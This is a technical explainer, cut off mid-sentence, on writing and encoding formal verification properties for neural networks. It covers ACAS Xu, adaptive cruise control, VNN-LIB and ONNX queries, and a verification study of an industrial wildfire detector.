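1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960,

the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest. An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4°, and a ψ close to π means that the aircraft are flying in opposite directions.

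Property 1 applies when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone (ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60). The score for "clear of conflict" must then be at most 1500. Property 8 applies when the previous advisory was "weak left", the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds, and the intruder is behind the drone and flying in nearly the same direction. The network must then choose either "clear of conflict" or "weak left".

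These are all ten properties, with the results that Katz and colleagues obtained in 2017:

| | Property in words | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear" score is at most 1500 | 45 | Proved for 41, timeout for 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
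| 4 | Intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower: not "clear" | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear" | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | False |
| 9 | Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
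| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear" | 1 | Proved |

Of the two false properties, only property 8 revealed a real fault. Its counterexample showed that the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

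ACAS Xu is unusually convenient because engineers can define the regions geometrically and check any counterexample independently against the table. They can normally do neither for a camera-based network. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* reports that regions are hard to specify except for simple problems with few inputs, so engineers usually check only inputs close to images they already have. This gives them no real guarantee for images they have not seen.

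### From a hazard to a property

Refaeli and colleagues started with situations in which a failure would do disproportionate damage and worked back to properties of the network. The same approach works for adaptive cruise control, which holds a car at a set speed and slows it down behind other vehicles. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained networks to imitate a production version of this function. The following steps use their numbers.

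1. Name the harm. The car speeds up when it is already too close to the car in front.
2. Find the output that would contribute to it. This is the acceleration a, which is positive when the car speeds up.
3. Describe the dangerous situation in terms of the network's inputs. These are the car's own speed v, the speed r of the car in front relative to it, and the distance D between them. The safe gap is the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds plus 5 metres, so the situation is D ≤ 1.5·v + 5.
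4. State what the output must be: a ≤ 0.
5. Add limits to the inputs and remove impossible combinations.
6. Try the property on something trustworthy, such as the production controller or a few cases that an expert has judged.

Step 5 is easy to neglect. Demarchi and colleagues let v range from 0 to 50 metres per second and r from −50 to 50. These ranges include a stationary car behind one reversing at 180 km/h. Adding the condition v + r ≥ 0 would exclude every case in which the car in front drives backwards.

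A property's meaning can change unnoticed in step 3. The paper defines the safe gap using the car's own speed, as above, but its printed formula, D ≤ 1.5·r + 5, uses the relative speed r. If a car is 20 metres behind another and both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the gap is far too small, but r is 0, so the printed formula excludes this case. It does include a car in front that is 30 metres away and pulling away at 20 metres per second, when speeding up would be harmless. The formula may be a misprint. If the verifier used it as printed, we can learn little about the hazard from the results. Checking a few hand-picked cases in step 6 would expose the mistake.

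The property failed on all three networks for which the paper gives results. Its counterpart, which forbids braking when the gap is longer than necessary, also failed on all three. Demarchi and colleagues then left out all cases within 20 metres of the dividing line, and each property held for one of the three networks. Some tolerance is reasonable because a network that imitates a controller will switch from speeding up to braking at a slightly different point. But 20 metres is a large part of the safe gap, which the rule sets at 50 metres for a speed of 108 km/h.

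### Testing a candidate property

Before running a verifier, the team should decide what it would do with a counterexample. If it would do nothing, the property isn't worth proving. Property 2 of ACAS Xu would probably have failed this test if someone had asked beforehand about the bias towards repeating advisories.

The region should also contain situations that can occur and in which the output can still affect what happens. Property 1 applies only to a drone flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, which is faster than sound at sea level. In property 3, the aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in under a second. A strong turn would move the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Withholding "clear of conflict" is correct here, but the proof does not show that the network warns early enough to prevent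 a collision. Property 4 is more useful in this respect because it leaves about 3 to 9 seconds before the aircraft would meet.

Some properties are true for uninteresting reasons, so it helps to check whether a network that ignored its inputs would satisfy them. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust. Demarchi and colleagues had three properties: the two about the gap and one that keeps the acceleration between −3 and 1. A network that always outputs zero satisfies all three, so proving them would not show that the car ever brakes. Requiring a ≤ −1 at very short distances would exclude that network. In the ACAS Xu set, by contrast, no constant output can satisfy both properties 5 and 6, which apply to the same network and require "strong right" in one region and "clear of conflict" in another. A property is also trivially true if its region is empty,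 for example because two limits contradict each other. Finding one valid input in the region rules this out.

A property can also require too much. If it requires the output to switch exactly at a boundary, it will fail on a network that learned the boundary from examples. If it requires a constant label across a region, it will fail when the region crosses a boundary between classes. The property should therefore exclude a gap around the boundary. The engineer should base the gap's width on the application, for instance on the accuracy of the distance sensor, rather than widen it until the proof succeeds.

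The last test is whether a verifier can decide the property in the time available. Katz and colleagues checked the local robustness of one ACAS Xu network around five points. At one of them, the proof took 6 seconds for input changes of up to 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, or about four hours, for changes of up to 0.1. The verifier timed out on Property 7, which covers every distance, direction and speed in the network's range. Tools have become much faster since 2017, but larger regions still tend to take longer. If a property takes too long to check, the team can divide its region into situations that matter separately, such as intruders ahead and intruders behind, and keep the proofs that finish even if others time out.

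### Are small pixel changes worth verifying?

For image networks, most researchers have settled on proving local robustness with a small limit on the change to each pixel. Critics doubt that this property has much to do with real failures.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) looked for real attacks in which the attacker had to keep the changes too small to notice, and found none. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it or write over it. Mangal and colleagues, who defend the property, state the objection that the limit on the size of changes is too weak, because real attackers don't have to respect it, and also too strong, because it assumes that they control every pixel. Accidental changes don't fit the limit well either, since glare or dirt on a lens can change many pixels by a lot.

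Protecting a network against small changes can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. In one comparison in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. If meaningless noise changes a network's answer, the network is relying on features unrelated to the object in the picture. They also argue that nobody can formally define when two images look alike to a person, while a limit on how much each pixel can change is at least exact. Methods developed for pixel limits have since helped with rotations and other realistic changes.

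A more practical defence of local robustness is that it is always available as a property to check. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) criticises the field for concentrating on it, but acknowledges that it remains well defined where describing the intended function is impractical or impossible. A set of test images can provide hundreds of queries for any classifier, and competition organisers can give every tool the same images and limits. This makes local robustness a good way to compare verifiers, whether or not it makes a product safer.

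Researchers also disagree about what a robustness proof means for the user of a running system. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns of "security theater", because a verifier can prove robustness around an image that an attacker has already altered. Mangal and colleagues maintain that a proof around the received image protects the user even if someone has tampered with that image. Both are right, under different assumptions about how far the attacker changed the image. The proof guarantees that the network gives the same label to every image within ε of the received one, so if the attacker stayed within ε, the original image has that label too. If the attacker went further, the network may have assigned the wrong label, and the proof shows only that nearby images get the same wrong label.

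The defenders of local robustness have their strongest case when a network fails the check. If an invisible change to an input flips the label, the network has a defect, whether or not an attacker would exploit it. Passing the check rules out only that defect, and is weak evidence that the network can handle fog, glare or an unfamiliar object. Much of the dispute disappears for networks with physical inputs, because ε can be set to the known error of a sensor. If the thermometers on a cooling tower are accurate to 0.1 °C, local robustness with ε = 0.1 at a given reading means that measurement error alone cannot change the operating mode the network chooses there.

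### Learning properties from data

Writing properties by hand is slow and error-prone, as *AutoSpec* (2024) notes, and several groups have tried to generate them automatically. *AutoSpec* derives them from data. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from older algorithms that do the same job as the network, in areas such as video streaming and network traffic control. Engineers can read the resulting properties, reject any that make no sense, and reuse the rest for other networks that do the same task.

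Other researchers look for properties inside the network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) starts with a weakness of local robustness. In a standard set of handwritten digits, a new image of a "1" is usually much further from every training image than the nearest misclassified image is, so proofs around the training images covered 0% of the test images.

Their alternative defines the region by which ReLUs are on and which are off. They run the training images of one digit through the network and count how often each ReLU is active. Those that are almost always on, or almost always off, form the digit's activation pattern, and the rest may take either state. The property is then

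for all x that produce the pattern for "1", F(x) = 1.

Patterns that a verifier could prove in this way covered up to 84% of the test images. Which images a pattern matches depends on how consistently a ReLU must behave to be included in it. When the pattern for "0" included only ReLUs that behaved identically for every training image of a zero, it matched 967 of the 980 test images of zeros, but also 20 images of other digits. Including ReLUs that behaved the same way for 99% of those training images reduced the matches to 775 images of zeros and 1 of another digit.

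In 2024, Geng and colleagues removed unnecessary neurons from the patterns and applied the method to ACAS Xu. They looked at head-on encounters in which the network's advisory was "weak left". Neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4.23% of that region, while the best learned pattern covered 32.43%. They also estimated patterns for VGG-19, a large image classifier, but existing verifiers could not prove them.

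Such proofs show that a network is consistent, not that it is correct. The pattern consists of the network's own neurons, so if an image of a "7" activates the pattern for "1", the verifier will prove that the network calls it a "1". In the 2022 experiments, one test image did activate the pattern for a class other than its label. Geng and colleagues treat it as an example of imperfect data, but the proof does not show whether the label or the network is wrong. Each retraining also requires finding new patterns.

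*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second trained network to recognise the relevant situation in camera images. A property could then require the driving network to output "decelerate" for every image in which the second network detects a stop sign. The paper suggests that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply these reference networks. A reference network makes it possible to write properties about objects instead of pixels, but the guarantee depends on that network's accuracy. If it misses a stop sign, the property requires nothing of the driving network for that image.

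## How are the network and the property put into a form a verifier accepts?

Most verifiers read two files. One holds the network in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, and the other holds the property in VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification queries. A team that has chosen a property then has five jobs:

1. Export the network to ONNX.
2. Write down the scaling between physical quantities and the numbers the network uses.
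3. Describe a violation of the property in VNN-LIB.
4. Search for a counterexample.
5. If the search finds none, run the proof.

### Exporting the network

An ONNX file stores a network as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication, addition and ReLU, together with the trained weights. *The CAISAR Platform* counts 193 operators in the format, and each verifier supports only some of them. Lin, He and colleagues tried to verify networks from databases and other computer systems in *NN4SysBench*, but α,β-CROWN lacked the "scatter" operator, and Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, lacked "slice" and several others. Comparing the exported file's operators with those the verifier supports is therefore a sensible first check.

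The export can also introduce errors. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that a verifier proves its result about the ONNX version of a network, while the team usually wants to know about the original. They describe the conversion as largely manual and unverified. A minimal check is to run the same test inputs through both versions and compare the outputs.

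### Writing down the violation

For example, the adaptive cruise control's inputs are the car's own speed, the relative speed of the car in front, and the gap between the two cars. Suppose that its developers divided both speeds by 50 and the gap by 100 before training, and that the car's software turns the network's output y into an acceleration a = 2y − 1. The team wants to prove that the car never speeds up in the following situation.

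| Quantity | In physical units | In the network's units |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 20 to 30 m/s | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Relative speed of the car in front | −20 to 0 m/s | −0.4 to 0 |
| Gap | 5 to 35 m | 0.05 to 0.35 |
| Forbidden result | acceleration above 0 | output above 0.5 |

The safe gap, 1.5 seconds of travel plus 5 metres, is at least 35 metres at these speeds, so the car is too close everywhere in this box. In VNN-LIB 1.0, the query looks roughly like this:

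```
(declare-const X_0 Real)    ; own speed / 50
(declare-const X_1 Real)    ; relative speed / 50
(declare-const X_2 Real)    ; gap / 100
(declare-const Y_0 Real)    ; network output

(assert (>= X_0 0.4))
(assert (<= X_0 0.6))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.4))
(assert (<= X_1 0.0))
(assert (>= X_2 0.05))
(assert (<= X_2 0.35))

(assert (>= Y_0 0.5))       ; the violation
```

Names beginning with X stand for inputs and names beginning with Y for outputs. All the assertions must hold at once, so the verifier has to determine whether any input in the box produces an output of 0.5 or more. The last line states the opposite of what the team wants because VNN-LIB has no way to write "for all inputs". The team has to rely on the fact that the output is below 0.5 for every input in the box exactly when none of them produces 0.5 or more.

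The writer has to do this negation by hand, and it is easy to get wrong. With `<=` in the last line, the verifier would return SAT for almost any sensible network, and the "counterexample" would be a car that correctly slows down. The exact negation of a ≤ 0 needs a strict `>`, which some tools cannot read. The parser in Agate, a newcomer at VNN-COMP 2026, did not support it. With `>=`, an acceleration of exactly zero also counts as a violation, so the query is slightly stricter than the requirement.

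Negation also swaps "and" with "or". A ten-class classifier is robust if the correct class scores higher than all nine others, so the violation is nine comparisons joined by "or". For the reduced YOLO object detector, the property is that at least one of its 845 candidate boxes still detects the object with enough confidence, so a counterexample is an image for which all 845 fail.

VNN-LIB files become long because every input needs its own limits. Cordeiro and colleagues give a robustness property for small images that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. In practice a script has to write these files, and a mistake in the script affects every query it produces.

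### Searching before proving

A search for a counterexample is worth running before attempting a proof, because finding one usually takes much less computation than a proof. A common method is projected gradient descent. It starts at a point in the box, calculates which small change to the inputs brings the output closest to a violation, makes that change, and moves any input that has left its limits back inside. It repeats these steps, often from several starting points.

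SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, runs such a search and then tries bound propagation without any splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, not far behind the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN, but it completed only 544 proofs, compared with the winner's 1,982.

A team should convert each counterexample back into physical units and replay it in the original software. For example, the input (0.5, −0.1, 0.3) means the car is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 metres behind a car that is 5 m/s slower. If the network outputs 0.6, the car speeds up at 0.2 m/s², which is a real violation. If the original software brakes instead, the mistake is in the export, the scaling or the query.

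The competition's organisers also replay counterexamples. Until 2026 they accepted inputs slightly outside the limits, which in effect enlarged the box and could make a true property appear violated. They now require the input to obey the limits exactly.

When the search finds nothing, the proof begins, often with the fastest method. The verifier NNV starts with coarse approximations and moves on to more precise ones, ending with an exact calculation where possible.

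### Moving part of the property into the network

The box in the example covers only some of the cases in which the car is too close. The full condition, D ≤ 1.5·v + 5, relates two inputs, so no single box can describe it. *The CAISAR Platform* describes a VNN-LIB 1.0 property as a set of limits on individual inputs and outputs, plus comparisons between outputs. Teams get around this restriction by adding layers to the network to calculate the quantities the property uses.

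For the cruise control, an extra connection can carry the speed and the gap past the network to a new output:

s = D − 1.5·v − 5 = 100·X_2 − 75·X_0 − 5.

The violation is then s ≤ 0 and Y_0 > 0.5. Both conditions concern only outputs. The box can now cover the full range of speeds and gaps.

LinearizeNN, a VNN-COMP benchmark, uses the same technique. Its contributors had approximated the steering network of a taxiing aircraft with a set of simple linear formulas, each for its own region, and wanted to prove that the approximation was close. The property for one region is

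A·x + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ A·x + b + U,

where A·x + b is the linear formula and L and U are the permitted errors. The limits on f(x) change with x, which VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express. The contributors therefore carried the inputs to the end of the network and added a linear layer there, so that the property needs only fixed limits.

Added layers can also encode physical laws. In the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, a network takes electricity demand and predicts a solution to the grid's planning problem. The contributors wanted to bound how badly a prediction could violate four kinds of constraint: the power balance at each node and the limits on lines, generators and voltage. The formulas involve squares, sines and cosines. VNN-LIB cannot express sines and cosines, so the contributors built the formulas into a second part of the network, which outputs the size of each violation. The query only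 has to check whether an output can exceed a threshold.

This moves the difficulty from the language to the verifier, which must now bound sines and cosines as well as ReLUs. The team must also trust the added layers, since a wrong sign in the power-balance formula would make the proof worthless. Even a correct proof for this benchmark provides little evidence about a real grid, because the benchmark's contributors adjusted the thresholds based on whether a simple attack could easily find a violation rather than what a grid can tolerate.

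### Placing a generator in front

When the input is an image, the added part can go at the front. The aircraft network in LinearizeNN originally steered using camera images. Its developers put a second network in front of it that generates a camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that control other features of the scene. The combined network takes these numbers and outputs a steering command. A property can then cover, for example, every position within two metres of the centre line, which nobody could express as limits on pixels.

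In a handwritten-digit benchmark from the developers of Marabou, a generator takes an image and a description of how to slant it, and a classifier must recognise the result for every slant in a given range. Refaeli and colleagues add an intensity layer and a blur network to the wildfire detector for a similar purpose.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it excludes wet runways if the generator never produces one. The problem is more serious in a third benchmark, where one network generates a picture of a car at a requested distance and another estimates the distance from the picture. A proof shows that the two networks agree, but both could associate 20 metres with a picture that doesn't match how a real car looks at that distance.

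### Joining copies of a network

A VNN-LIB 1.0 property can describe only one run of a network. Monotonicity compares two, so it has to be checked on side-by-side copies of the network, as Katz and colleagues did. Lin and colleagues call this a dual model and make it output the difference between the two results. One of their networks estimates how many rows a database query will return. If the second query covers a wider range of years than the first and is otherwise identical, its estimate must not be smaller, so the difference y₁ − y₂ must not be positive.

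The extra copy makes verification slower, but not always by much. For the largest video-streaming network tested, α,β-CROWN took about 6 seconds on average for properties of a single run and 8.9 seconds for monotonicity.

Researchers also join copies of a network end to end to represent steps in time. For example, a network that controls internet congestion should eventually, but not necessarily immediately, send data faster once conditions improve. To check this, each copy's output is fed into the next copy, and the property concerns only the last output.

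If a network is allowed some mistakes, one approach is to count proofs. In one example, a network predicts whether a location belongs to a stored set. The map is divided into 10,000 equal cells, and the verifier runs a query for each. The share of cells proved is an estimate of how much of the map is safe. This estimate is cautious because a cell where the property fails may still be mostly safe.

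### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

This joining and extending is necessary because VNN-LIB 1.0 assumes one network with one input and one output. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lists further faults in version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so developers' tools accepted incompatible variants. Users could not specify in a query whether the verifier should reason about exact real numbers or the rounded numbers that computers use. It also did not define exactly what a query meant, so nobody could prove that a verifier handled queries correctly.

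In version 2.0, each query begins by declaring its networks. For the cruise control, the team might want to prove that a longer gap never leads to less acceleration when both speeds stay the same. Without the version line and the limits on each input, the query is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input in1 real [3])
  (declare-output out1 real [1]))

(declare-network f_copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input in2 real [3])
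  (declare-output out2 real [1]))

(assert (== in1[0] in2[0]))      ; same own speed
(assert (== in1[1] in2[1]))      ; same relative speed
(assert (<= in1[2] in2[2]))      ; no longer gap in run 1
(assert (> out1[0] out2[0]))     ; yet more acceleration
```

The line `equal-to f` declares that both runs use the same network file. The verifier can then reuse bounds from one copy for the other, which Roy and colleagues expect to save a great deal of time. When a team merges two copies into one file by hand, the verifier cannot easily reuse bounds, and it checks a different file from the one the product uses. A related keyword, `isomorphic-to`, declares two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as the versions before and after retraining.

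Queries can also refer to values inside a network and to networks with several inputs or outputs. Each query must state a number type. The example uses `real`, which lets the verifier ignore rounding, and the team accepts that the proof may then not hold for the running software.

The only arithmetic operations in version 2.0 are addition, subtraction and multiplication. It could therefore state the cruise control's safe gap or LinearizeNN's condition directly, but the power-grid benchmark would still need added layers in the network to compute its sines and cosines.

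Developers have adopted the new version quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a 2.0 version. Four benchmarks in the second track existed only in 2.0, including one on monotonicity in ACAS Xu. Most tools could handle most of the 2.0 files, but they fell back on version 1.0 for files with features they didn't support. The organisers plan to use only 2.0 in 2027.

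### What exactly does an ONNX file mean?

Even a precise query can refer to a network whose meaning is not precisely defined, because ONNX has no formal semantics, meaning no exact mathematical definition of what each operator computes. Cordeiro and colleagues quote the documentation for convolution, the main operation in image networks, which describes the operator only as one that "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". For details, the documentation of several operators refers readers to other software, such as PyTorch.

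Ordinary users rarely notice when an operator lacks a precise definition, because they can run the file and look at the results. But if the verifier's developers interpreted an operator differently from the developers of the software in the product, the proof is about a different network from the one the product runs. Two verifiers may also disagree about the same file without either containing a clear bug, because there is no definition to check them against.

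A working group has been preparing exact definitions for a safety-related part of ONNX since 2024, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues have defined VNN-LIB 2.0 relative to a "network theory", a list of what any network format must supply, including the function that each network computes. Only this theory needs updating when ONNX changes. They have also checked VNN-LIB's own definitions for consistency using Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs. The query language is now rigorous, but an exact definition of convolution is still missing. Until there is one, a team should at least record which versions of ONNX and VNN-LIB it used, which Roy and colleagues say people sometimes omit.

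### When the network changes to fit the tool

Adding layers around a network doesn't change the network itself, but people often do alter the network because no verifier can handle the original. Lin and colleagues are unusually open about this, publishing both a "vanilla" version of their benchmarks, with the networks as originally proposed, and a "compatible" version that current tools can read.

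The largest change was to the database lookup, or "learned index", where one larger network replaced a tree of networks and the switch between them. Lin and colleagues trained the replacement on 150,000 keys. They warn that a violation in one of their networks does not necessarily mean that the original is unsafe.

A proof about the replacement also does not show that the original is safe, which matters more to anyone hoping for a guarantee. The original's output can jump where it switches from one network to another, and large errors could occur at these points. The replacement is a single ReLU network, which is continuous, so it lacks these jumps, which are among the places an engineer would most want to check.

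The vision-transformer benchmark uses networks with fewer layers and replaces layer normalisation with batch normalisation. Layer normalisation divides a layer's values by their standard deviation, which the network has to recalculate for every input. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed numbers instead, so it amounts to one multiplication and one addition per value, which verifiers handle easily. The resulting networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The reduced YOLO detector is a new, smaller network that was also trained on attacked images, so it differs from the original in behaviour as well as size.

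Some alterations do not change the function a network computes. Many tools cannot read the networks in one benchmark because they have many parallel paths, so the benchmark's contributor stacked the paths into ordinary layers, with zeros for the missing connections. A proof about the rewritten network also holds for the original, apart from any differences in rounding.

For a retrained replacement, a proof carries over only if the team can also show that the two networks behave alike. If the original f and the replacement g never differ by more than δ anywhere in the input region, and g(x) ≤ c − δ throughout it, then f(x) ≤ c there too. But the bound on the difference must itself be verified, and that involves the original network, which the tools cannot read. Such a bound is hard to verify even when the tools can read both networks. *The CAISAR Platform* reports that every verifier timed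 out on a pair of networks with only five inputs, each between 0 and 1, and a permitted difference of 0.125.

The simplest solution is to use the altered network in the product.

### Between physical units and network inputs

Even when the network is unaltered, a proof does not cover what happens before the first layer or after the last. Cordeiro and colleagues write the complete calculation as u(f(e(x))), where e turns a real situation into the network's inputs, f is the network, and u turns its outputs into a decision. They call the difference between a real-world requirement and a property of f the "embedding gap".

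For the cruise control, e divides by 50 or 100 and u computes 2y − 1. The limits in the VNN-LIB file are correct only for these scalings. If the developers retrained the network with speeds divided by 60, the old limits of 0.4 and 0.6 would mean 24 to 36 m/s instead of 20 to 30 m/s. The verifier would accept the file without a warning and might well prove the property for the wrong range of speeds.

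Non-numeric inputs cause another mismatch. A yes-or-no input usually enters the network as 0 or 1. Encoding this exactly doubles the number of cases in the query for each such input, so ten of them produce 1,024 cases. Most people therefore allow any value from 0 to 1. A proof over this larger region is still valid, but the verifier may return a counterexample with an input of 0.97, which means neither yes nor no.

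Processing after the network can matter just as much. An object detector normally discards overlapping boxes before reporting its detections. The YOLO property covers only the network's raw output, so it would still hold if this step discarded the only correct box.

Two tools try to close the gap by including the scaling in the specification. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a language in which engineers write the requirement in real-world terms, along with the functions e and u. It translates this into queries for a verifier and can pass the result to Agda for a proof about the rest of the program. Its developers used it to prove that a simulated car stays on the road, though they call the example a toy. CAISAR, which works with more verifiers, adds the scaling to the ONNX file as extra operators.

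The CAISAR team tested this on ACAS Xu. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1500, but the network's own output is a scaled number. To recover the score, one multiplies the output by about 373.95 and adds 7.52, so the limit in the network's units is

(1500 − 7.52) / 373.95 ≈ 3.99.

Engineers usually do this conversion by hand. The team instead wrote the properties in physical units and let the extra operators convert them. The requirements stayed the same, but the verifiers' results did not:

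- PyRAT timed out on four properties that it had proved in the usual form in 13 to 156 seconds.
- The verifier nnenum gave the same answers at almost the same speed for seven properties, but crashed on the other three because of a known bug in how it reads ONNX files.
- Marabou could not read the new files at all.
- Marabou's Python version, which supports more operators, reported counterexamples to three properties that are true.

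Part of the slowdown occurs because CAISAR splits the inputs into individual values to add the scaling, while verifiers are fastest with whole arrays. If the scaling is fixed, the team can build it into the first layer's weights instead. For example, if that layer computes W·(x/50) + b, the team can divide the weights by 50 once and use (W/50)·x + b. The network then takes inputs in metres per second with no extra operators, and the query uses the same limits as the requirement.

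## What did verification find in a working wildfire detector?

Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, has an airborne platform that uses two neural networks to detect wildfires in infrared images. The company and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem have been trying to verify it since 2022 through a joint project, veriFIRE. In June 2026 they published results for two properties. The verifier answered every query about the first property and found that the network violated it for 44% of the samples. It ran out of time on most of the samples for the second property.

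### The detector and its requirements

The queries concern one of the two networks, a classifier that takes a crop of an infrared image and returns one number, its confidence that the crop shows a fire. Each crop is 25 by 25 pixels with two channels, or 1,250 input values. The network has three convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling (which keeps only the largest value in each small window), and then two fully connected layers. It has 92,481 parameters, which is small for an image network. But a convolution reuses its weights at every position, so the hidden layers compute almost 40,000 values per crop before pooling.

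Refaeli and colleagues describe the platform as a real-world, safety-critical system. But they write that industrial models are often larger than the ones they studied, and that verification needs more work before it can become a standard part of development. So the study is a trial on an industrial network, and Elbit does not yet require these proofs before it releases a new version.

In the project's first paper, from 2022, Refaeli and colleagues explained that their customers cared little about local robustness. The customers wanted consistency, meaning that if the system recognises a fire, it should still recognise it when the fire becomes more intense. The second property in the 2026 study concerns blur, which differs from one sensor to another because of small variations in manufacturing.

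### One input for a brighter fire

Each sample for the first property pairs a background crop b with a target t, the pattern of brightness that a fire adds to the image. To make the fire brighter, the team multiplies the target by a number s:

x(s) = b + s·t.

At s = 1 the crop contains the original fire, and at s = 2 the fire is twice as bright. The target is zero throughout the first channel, so only the second channel changes.

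This formula is already a network layer, with the single number s as its input, the values in t as its weights and the values in b as its biases. The team placed such a layer in front of the detector f for each sample. The property is then

for all s from 1 to 2, f(b + s·t) ≥ f(b + t).

The team computes the right-hand side, a fixed number, by running the detector once on the original crop. The verifier therefore needs only one copy of the network, with one varying input and a fixed limit on its output.

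The layer also scales the fire's contribution to every pixel by the same factor. If a fire adds 0.10 to a pixel at its centre and 0.02 to one at its edge, doubling its intensity raises these amounts to 0.20 and 0.04. Separate limits for each pixel would also allow images in which the edge brightens and the centre does not. However, the property covers only fires that brighten without changing shape, so it excludes fires that spread into neighbouring pixels as they grow.

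### What the first set of queries showed

The team ran 2,011 queries with α,β-CROWN, each on one CPU, and all finished within five minutes. The verifier proved the property for 1,134 samples (56.39%) and found counterexamples for the other 877 (43.61%). Proofs took 237 seconds on average and counterexamples 212 seconds.

Finding counterexamples took surprisingly long for a query with one input. Evaluating a network of this size at a thousand values of s should take only seconds, and would find any drop in confidence that spans more than a thousandth of the range.

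For each of the 877 failures, there is a brighter version of the same fire that gets a lower confidence. This is an odd fault in a fire detector, but it doesn't mean the system would miss 877 fires. The property has no alarm threshold, so a fall in confidence from 0.99 to 0.98 counts the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0.1. The published results include the number of violations but not how far the confidence fell in each.

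Very small violations are a particular concern because the two sides of the inequality are equal at s = 1. α,β-CROWN proves strict inequalities of the form F(x) > 0 (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). Here F would be the change in confidence, which is exactly zero at s = 1, so the strict inequality is false for every network. One remedy is to allow a small tolerance, and Li and colleagues use one millionth in a similar case from control theory. With a tolerance that small, a drop in the fifth decimal place would still count as a counterexample. Replaying the 877 counterexamples and recording each drop would show how many are large enough to matter.

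### Brighter than the baseline, but not always rising

The property is also weaker than monotonicity in the full sense, which compares any two intensities:

for all s and s′ with 1 ≤ s ≤ s′ ≤ 2, f(b + s′·t) ≥ f(b + s·t).

The 2022 paper defined the requirement this way. The 2026 queries compare every brighter fire only with the baseline at s = 1. Suppose the confidence is 0.70 at s = 1, rises to 0.95 at s = 1.4 and falls to 0.75 at s = 2. The checked property holds because the confidence never falls below 0.70, even though it drops by 0.20 as the fire brightens from 1.4 to 2 times its original brightness.

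Every sample that fails the weaker property also fails the full one, so at most 56.39% of the samples are fully monotone. A proof of the weaker property is still useful because it guarantees that if the detector raises an alarm for the original fire, it will also raise one for the same fire at any brightness up to double, whatever the alarm threshold. The guarantee doesn't help in the example if the aircraft first sees the fire at 1.4 times the baseline and the threshold is 0.90, because the alarm would start and then stop as the fire got worse.

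Checking full monotonicity may not be much harder, since only one input varies. ExactLine, a method from Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), follows a straight line of inputs through a network and records each point where a ReLU switches on or off, or where a different value becomes the largest in a pooling window. The output changes at a constant rate between neighbouring points, so the network is monotone along the line exactly when its outputs at the recorded points, taken in order, never fall.

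ExactLine handles convolution, max pooling and batch normalisation, and often takes only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On an ACAS Xu network, it found a stretch of "strong left" advisories within a range of "weak left" that a plot of sampled points had missed. If the wildfire detector uses ReLUs, the same method could find where its confidence starts to fall and by how much, which would also settle the question of the tolerance. Alternatively, α,β-CROWN can compute bounds on a network's derivatives, so a team could use it to try to prove that the slope of the confidence with respect to s is never negative.

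### Four inputs for blur

Blur spreads the light from a small fire over several pixels. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for this, which the team extended to include the fire's intensity. It takes four numbers:

- x and y, the fire's offset from the centre of the crop, each between −0.5 and 0.5;
- σ, the width of the blur, which depends on how the individual sensor was made;
- I, the fire's intensity.

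The ranges for σ and I are confidential. The formula returns a 5-by-5-pixel patch, which goes in the middle of the crop's second channel.

The formula contains nonlinear operations that verifiers do not usually support in a network file. The team therefore trained a second network, B, to imitate it. B has four inputs, three hidden layers of 64, 128 and 64 neurons, and 25 outputs, one for each pixel of the patch. A fixed layer E adds the patch to the background: its biases are the background's pixel values, and its weights carry the 25 outputs to the right places. If p stands for the four numbers and P for the box of their permitted values, the property is

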